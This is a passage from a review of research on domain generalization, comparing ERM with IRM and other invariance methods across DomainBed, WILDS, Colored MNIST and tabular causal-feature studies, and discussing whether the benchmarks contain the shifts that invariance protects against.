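Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat in the 2021 paper that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but their results show CORAL averaging 65.0% with leave-one-environment-out selection, 1.8 points more than ERM. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. They report that none of the improvements over ERM is statistically significant, and they recommend either ERM or CORAL to practitioners.

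"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" leaves open whether some method can beat plain training (ERM). The 2020 version says that substantial improvements on these datasets "proved challenging", and the 2021 version adds that a negative claim of this kind holds only for the setting tested. The paper also questions whether these are the right datasets, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would just label a few. It suggests medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

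*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that information about the test data can still leak into DomainBed results through the range of hyperparameters that researchers search. It recommends testing each trained model on several environments instead of one.

### Real-world shifts and recent comparisons

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built the *WILDS* benchmark from problems people face when using these models. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from 5 hospitals, animal photographs from 323 cameras, product reviews by 2,586 users and computer code from 8,421 repositories. The team chose datasets where the shift causes a large drop in performance and left out several where it does not.

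ERM did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution on every dataset in Koh and colleagues' benchmark. The gap remained when they used existing methods designed for distribution shift, including IRM. In linear theory, IRM's main weakness is a shortage of environments. That is a less convincing explanation here, because several of these datasets have far more environments than DomainBed's three to six.

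Newer work shows the same pattern. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies DomainBed's procedure to models that combine several kinds of input, and finds that specialized methods make only marginal gains over ERM. That result is not specific to IRM, but Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) tested IRMv1 and found that it performed close to ERM on both PACS and VLCS.

### Bigger networks, augmentation and pretraining

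DomainBed uses ResNet-50, a fairly large image network, for everything except the MNIST datasets. It also augments the training images with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. In the 2021 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, and that augmentation added 0.5. These averages include the two MNIST datasets, which the changes did not affect, so the larger network raised accuracy on the other five by about 5 points, several times the average gap between ERM and IRM.

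This helps explain why ERM beat most older published results. It does not directly explain why IRM failed to beat ERM, because both used the same network and augmentation, but augmentation may have had an indirect effect. In the 2020 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network trained on images of the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. If augmentation has already removed a spurious correlation, IRM has less to remove.

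Another reason for the near-ties is that many of the methods can behave like ERM. IRM becomes ERM as λ approaches zero, and selecting λ by accuracy in the training environments tends to favour small values.

Pretraining could matter in a similar way. DomainBed starts with a ResNet-50 that has already learned to classify photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that among such pretrained networks, ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on accuracy in new environments. In their 2021 results for PACS, ERM gets 97.2% on photographs but 79.3% on sketches. We would expect this gap if pretraining had covered photographs better than sketches, though photographs may also just be easier to classify.

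The problem is worse for models trained on images from all over the web, because they may have already seen images like those in the held-out environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) concludes that training on such data creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalization. Like network size, though, pretraining benefits both IRM and ERM, so it can explain why both score high and perhaps why IRM has little room to improve on ERM. It can't explain why IRM does worse than ERM on DomainNet.

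### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail in a new environment because its features are wrong or because the last layer combines good features badly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tried to separate these causes:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments, using DomainBed's datasets and methods.
2. They froze the features.
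3. They trained a new linear classifier on those features with data from all the environments, including the test environment, but not with the images used for the final test.

Using data from the test environment is cheating, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows how much useful information the features contain. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same data, though it fell about 5 points short in a few environments. The same method worked much less well on a network with only its original pretraining, so the good features did not come from pretraining alone.

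Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the harder problem is finding a classifier that uses them robustly. Their conclusion is plausible for these datasets. But a classifier trained on labelled test data can also exploit correlations specific to the test environment, so its high accuracy does not show that its features are invariant.

They then compared methods for training the last layer without cheating. The table averages their results over each dataset's test environments. "Reweighted ERM" gives less weight to environments with more data.

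| Method | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

On DomainNet, IRM now beats ERM by about two points overall and does better in five of the six environments. Its large deficit in DomainBed therefore probably arose because a whole deep network is hard to train with the IRM penalty, or because the resulting features were worse. But reweighted ERM does just as well as IRM without an invariance penalty. IRM sums the average error of each environment, which, like reweighting, keeps large environments from dominating, and this may explain its entire gain.

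The same paper proposes Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), which rescales the features in each environment so that they have the same variance and no correlation with one another. It also requires the average features of each training environment to have no effect on the prediction. For a new environment, it rescales using the average of the training adjustments. IRM discards features whose relation to the label varies between environments, whereas DARE tries to align them so that the classifier can still use them. DARE has the highest average on three of the four datasets, which suggests that discarding unstable features can be too cautious when the new environment is not very different from the old ones.

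*When Shift Happens* also reports that models perform better out of distribution when they use all the available variables instead of discarding the non-causal ones. It attributes both this result and ERM's strength to hidden confounding, where an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label.

### Large differences between training environments

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer another explanation: ERM itself learns something close to the invariant predictor if the training environments differ enough. They tested this on Colored MNIST by changing the share of images whose colour contradicts the label in the second training environment from 20% to 50%. The first environment stayed at 10% and the test environment at 90%. The test accuracies were:

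| Method | Training at 10% and 20% | Training at 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

ERM did improve, but the change also made colour less predictive. Colour is right in 85% of the pooled training images in the first case and 70% in the second, which is below the 75% limit for shape. Because ERM trains only on the pooled data, two environments where colour is wrong in 0% and 30% of images would give it the same data as two where it is wrong in 15%. A larger difference between environments therefore cannot help ERM unless the pooled correlation also changes.

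Their regression experiment has the same flaw. A variable that is an effect of Y becomes noisier as they add environments, and its noise variance averages 2 in one dataset and 15.5 in the other. ERM relies on this variable less in the second dataset, but it would rely on it just as little if the noise variance were 15.5 in every environment and there were no shift.

Zheng and Teng also give theoretical bounds on the error, but these do not support the explanation. The bounds are supposed to hold for any estimate, regardless of how it was obtained. The bound for noisy labels cannot be right as stated, because with enough environments, a classifier that got every yes-or-no answer wrong would violate it.

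The paper's experiments favour IRM more than its argument suggests. Moving the second environment to 50% raised IRM's test accuracy by 42 points and ERM's by 21, which put IRM ahead of ERM. However, IRM's score with the original environments depends heavily on the setup. Another version in the paper, labelled IRMΩ, reached 42.8% with those environments and 50.1% with the more different ones.

Zheng and Teng also swapped the colours in the test images to see how much each model relied on them. On images from the 10% environment, the swap changed ERM's accuracy by 33 points and IRM's by 10 after training on the 10% and 50% environments. After training on the 10% and 20% environments, it changed ERM's accuracy by 55 points and IRM's by 67.

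## Whether the tests contain the shifts that invariance guards against

ERM matches or beats IRM on most of these benchmarks, but this is evidence that causal invariance does not help in practice only if relying on spurious correlations lowers a model's score in the test environments. If cows stand on grass as often in the test photographs as in training, a model that uses grass will beat one that ignores it, and its score will not show how well it would recognize a cow on a beach.

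### How large the shift has to be

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks do not contain the shifts that invariance guards against. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the correlation between non-causal features and the label must either reverse in the test environment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

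A small example shows where the threshold lies. Suppose an invariant feature is normally distributed around +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with variance 1, and an environmental feature behaves the same way in training. ERM gives the two features equal weight. The table shows the effect of changing the environmental feature's mean in the test.

| Mean of the environmental feature in the test | ERM, both features | Invariant feature only |
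|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 (no information) | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

The environmental feature can lose more than half its strength before a predictor that ignores it becomes more accurate than ERM. By that point, ERM's accuracy has fallen by eight points. So a large drop in ERM's accuracy, which Koh and colleagues looked for when they chose the WILDS datasets, does not guarantee that an invariant predictor would be more accurate.

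### Accuracy on the line as a warning sign

Spurious features are hard to measure directly in photographs, so Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues use an indirect sign, the relationship between models' in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. The pattern held for variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for wildlife photographs.

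If models differ mainly in how much they use a spurious feature, and that feature hurts accuracy on the test distribution, the models that use it most should score highest in distribution and lowest out of distribution. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on the line, where models that score higher in distribution also score higher out of distribution, as a sign that a benchmark lacks harmful shifts. They find it in most of the leading datasets they audited. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

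The sign can mislead, however, because models also differ in how well they extract the invariant feature. Suppose this feature has mean 0.5, 1 and 2 in three networks, and the environmental feature reverses completely in the test. With ERM's weights, the networks score 87%, 92% and 99% in distribution and 25%, 50% and 91% out of distribution. The two accuracies rise together, which is accuracy on the line, yet each network would do better in the test without the environmental feature, scoring 69%, 84% and 98%. Accuracy on the line is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a benchmark lacks harmful shifts.

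Colored MNIST contains a harmful shift when its 90% environment is held out, but the results also depend on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a training environment in which the colour correlation was also reversed, and the standard methods' worst accuracy moved much closer to their typical accuracy.

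IRM may not beat ERM even on a test that contains the kind of shift it guards against. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report that the accuracy of ERM, IRM and four other established methods fell to about 10% on Colored MNIST with reversed colours. Their own causal method, which trains the classifier against an adversary that constructs plausible new environments, reached 76%, about as much as the label noise allows. On PACS and Office-Home, it was only competitive with the others. We would expect this pattern if Colored MNIST contains the relevant shift and the other two benchmarks mostly do not, but the results do not support IRM itself.

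### Harmful shifts hidden in an average

A benchmark can also contain harmful shifts that disappear in its average score. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for them with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models of many kinds on the same training environments, and measure each model's in-distribution accuracy.
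2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for the subset of a given size on which OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses ranks instead of accuracies, so a few unusual models affect it less. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and Camelyon contains tissue slides.

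| Dataset | Correlation, whole test set | Size of subset | Share of test set | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
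| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Across each of the seven test sets as a whole, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Each test set also contains a subset where this correlation is negative, but the subset makes up more than half of the test set only for the chest X-rays.

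Anyone who selects examples for showing a pattern will find the pattern in them, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. If the pattern had come only from chance errors, it should have vanished in those last models. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. When the team chose the X-ray subset using some families of architectures and tested it on others, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

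These checks make it unlikely that the search alone produced the pattern. The paper concludes that using rank correlations leaves its findings unchanged, but the rank correlations for PACS and hospital 5 are positive, so a few unusual models may be responsible for those two results. The team also held out models rather than images, so the results show that better models do worse on these particular images, but we do not know whether the same would be true of new images from the same hospital or camera.

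A negative correlation can also arise without a spurious feature. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cow "horse", better models will more reliably answer "cow" and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by looking at the examples that models misclassify most often, where correlations were mostly close to zero. That check is weak for small subsets, because if nearly every model is wrong, accuracy hardly varies and cannot correlate with anything. For some larger subsets of X-rays, the correlation became negative, reaching −0.44. Labelling mistakes can hardly explain 77% of the X-rays, but differences in labelling practice might explain some of them, since the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines.

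Some evidence suggests that the subsets have meaningful content. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones include well-centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs makes up 68% of the subset, modestly more than its 61% share of the whole test set.

A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is gained or lost. A model that loses one point on 77% of the X-rays and gains ten on the rest gains 1.5 points overall. The team released the subsets, and comparing IRM with ERM on them would test invariance more directly than the benchmark averages do.

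### Testing causal features directly

IRM could fail either because it does not find the causal features or because causal features do not help. To separate these possibilities, Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by hand for 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). The tasks used tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Unlike pixels, the columns in these tables have meanings, so people can judge which ones are causes.

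For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features into groups. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, education and past smoking count as causal. Obesity and diet are "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them. Hypertension, an effect of diabetes, is anti-causal. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and selected models by in-distribution accuracy.

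In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, within the margin of error. In seven of the tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The drop in accuracy in new environments was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with only the causal features in just one task, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome. Even features caused by the label improved out-of-distribution accuracy when added to the causal features, in all five tasks that had them.

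The size of the gap varies widely across tasks. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, the out-of-distribution results span no more than about one percentage point for diabetes and for unemployment, but about 20 points for income.

Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and four related methods, including REx. None of them improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal features. In three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on the hand-picked causal sets. Nastl and Hardt point out that IRM may have found similar features or may just have predicted poorly.

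Nastl and Hardt do not regard their results as refuting causal theory. In theory, a model that uses only the label's direct causes has the lowest worst-case error if the data include all of those causes, the label's mechanism stays the same and the other variables may change by any amount. When the changes are milder, other features can still be worth using. Nastl and Hardt doubt that real tabular datasets meet these assumptions, and they say supporters of causal methods should produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed. They suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

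### Did the causal features stay stable?

In a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three tasks where causal features had done especially badly: income, public health coverage and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between environments. That relation changed a great deal for some causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, but hardly at all for many non-causal features. Models that used these non-causal features therefore had extra information that stayed reliable.

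Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed hidden confounders, but there is another possibility. In theory, the label has a stable relation to all its direct causes together, so its relation to any single cause can change even if the mechanism does not. For example, education may predict income differently in a state with older workers. Large changes in how single features relate to the label therefore do not prove that the full set of causes was unstable.

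The reply also includes a simulation in which the label is y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise. The researchers call x causal and the features r non-causal, and they change s from 1 in training to −1 in the test. The model that uses only x then performs best in the test. But r enters the equation for y just as x does, so the result shows only that it helps to drop features whose effect reverses, and provides no separate evidence about causes.

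The reply makes Nastl and Hardt's study seem a less fair test of causal theory. But the reply is less helpful to anyone who wants to use causal features in practice, because if experts with access to the research literature cannot pick out stable features, it is unclear who can.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, ICLR 2026) examines hidden confounders. In one of its simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a hidden variable causes environments with higher average X to have lower average Y. A regression on the pooled data therefore learns that Y falls as X rises. IRM, REx and a robust-optimization method make much the same mistake. Giving the regression summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, recovers the right direction, and adding a variable that carries information about the hidden confounder improves the predictions further.

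Reddy and colleagues conclude that under this kind of shift, a model should learn both invariant relationships and ones specific to each environment. Non-causal features can help because they stand in for the missing confounder. They also compared methods using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features, and the table gives the accuracy in percent. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

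| Method | OOD, causal | OOD, arguably causal | OOD, all features | In distribution, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

For XGBoost, using all the features instead of only the causal ones adds 7.1 points of accuracy out of distribution, but 6.8 of those come from the arguably causal features. For the neural network, adding the remaining features slightly reduces accuracy. So most of the accuracy lost here by using only the causal features comes from leaving out plausible causes, and these figures are weak evidence that clearly non-causal features help.

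IRM with all features loses 6.3 points in new environments, while the neural network loses 10.3. But IRM starts 12.4 points lower, so it is still 8.4 points behind in the new environments, and its smaller drop is of little use to someone who needs accurate predictions.

### When a few labelled target examples are available

All these comparisons assume that the user has no labelled data from the new environment, but a hospital could often label a few dozen of its own cases. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge helps in that situation.

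One paper studies linear regression with plenty of data from the training (source) environment and a little from the new (target) one. Causal knowledge is usually incomplete, so it gives a list of feature sets that might be invariant. In a skin cancer example, researchers may know the causes of the disease but not whether one of its symptoms looks the same in the new population. One feature set includes that symptom and the other leaves it out. Source data alone cannot show which set is better, however much of it there is.

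Each candidate set gives a predictor trained on the source data. The margin of a candidate is the difference between its expected squared error in the target environment and that of the best candidate. Ignoring constants, Kostin and colleagues prove that a learner can reliably match the best candidate if the other margins are larger than

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled target examples)

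Ten features give 1,024 possible feature sets. The threshold is about 0.14 with 50 target examples and about 0.014 with 500. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples may require a much larger margin, on the order of the square root of the threshold, or about 0.37 with 50 examples.

Their procedure avoids this in two stages. It first trains a new model on half the target data and discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. This protects against doing worse than a model trained on target data alone. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, discards those too far from the combination, and repeats until nothing changes.

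Kostin and colleagues also prove that the threshold is essentially the best possible. If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited source data. To get within ε of the lowest possible error with d features, a model trained only on target data needs a number of target examples proportional to d/ε. In favourable cases, a good list of candidates reduces this to a number proportional to d. For ten features and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 examples versus 10, again ignoring constants.

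Large shifts favour causal knowledge because they widen the gap in error between the causal rule and the pooled rule. In the three-variable example from the IRM paper, the pooled rule's error becomes so large when X₂ is set very high that a few labelled examples would reveal it. If X₂ barely changes, the pooled rule still predicts better, so discarding X₂ for the sake of invariance increases the error.

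The guarantees hold only if there is enough source data to estimate each candidate well and the inputs themselves don't shift too far. Kostin and colleagues report that experiments on real-world causal benchmarks support the theory. Their main theorems hold for any list of candidates, whether or not it came from causal reasoning, so causal knowledge helps here to the extent that it keeps the list short and puts a good predictor on it.
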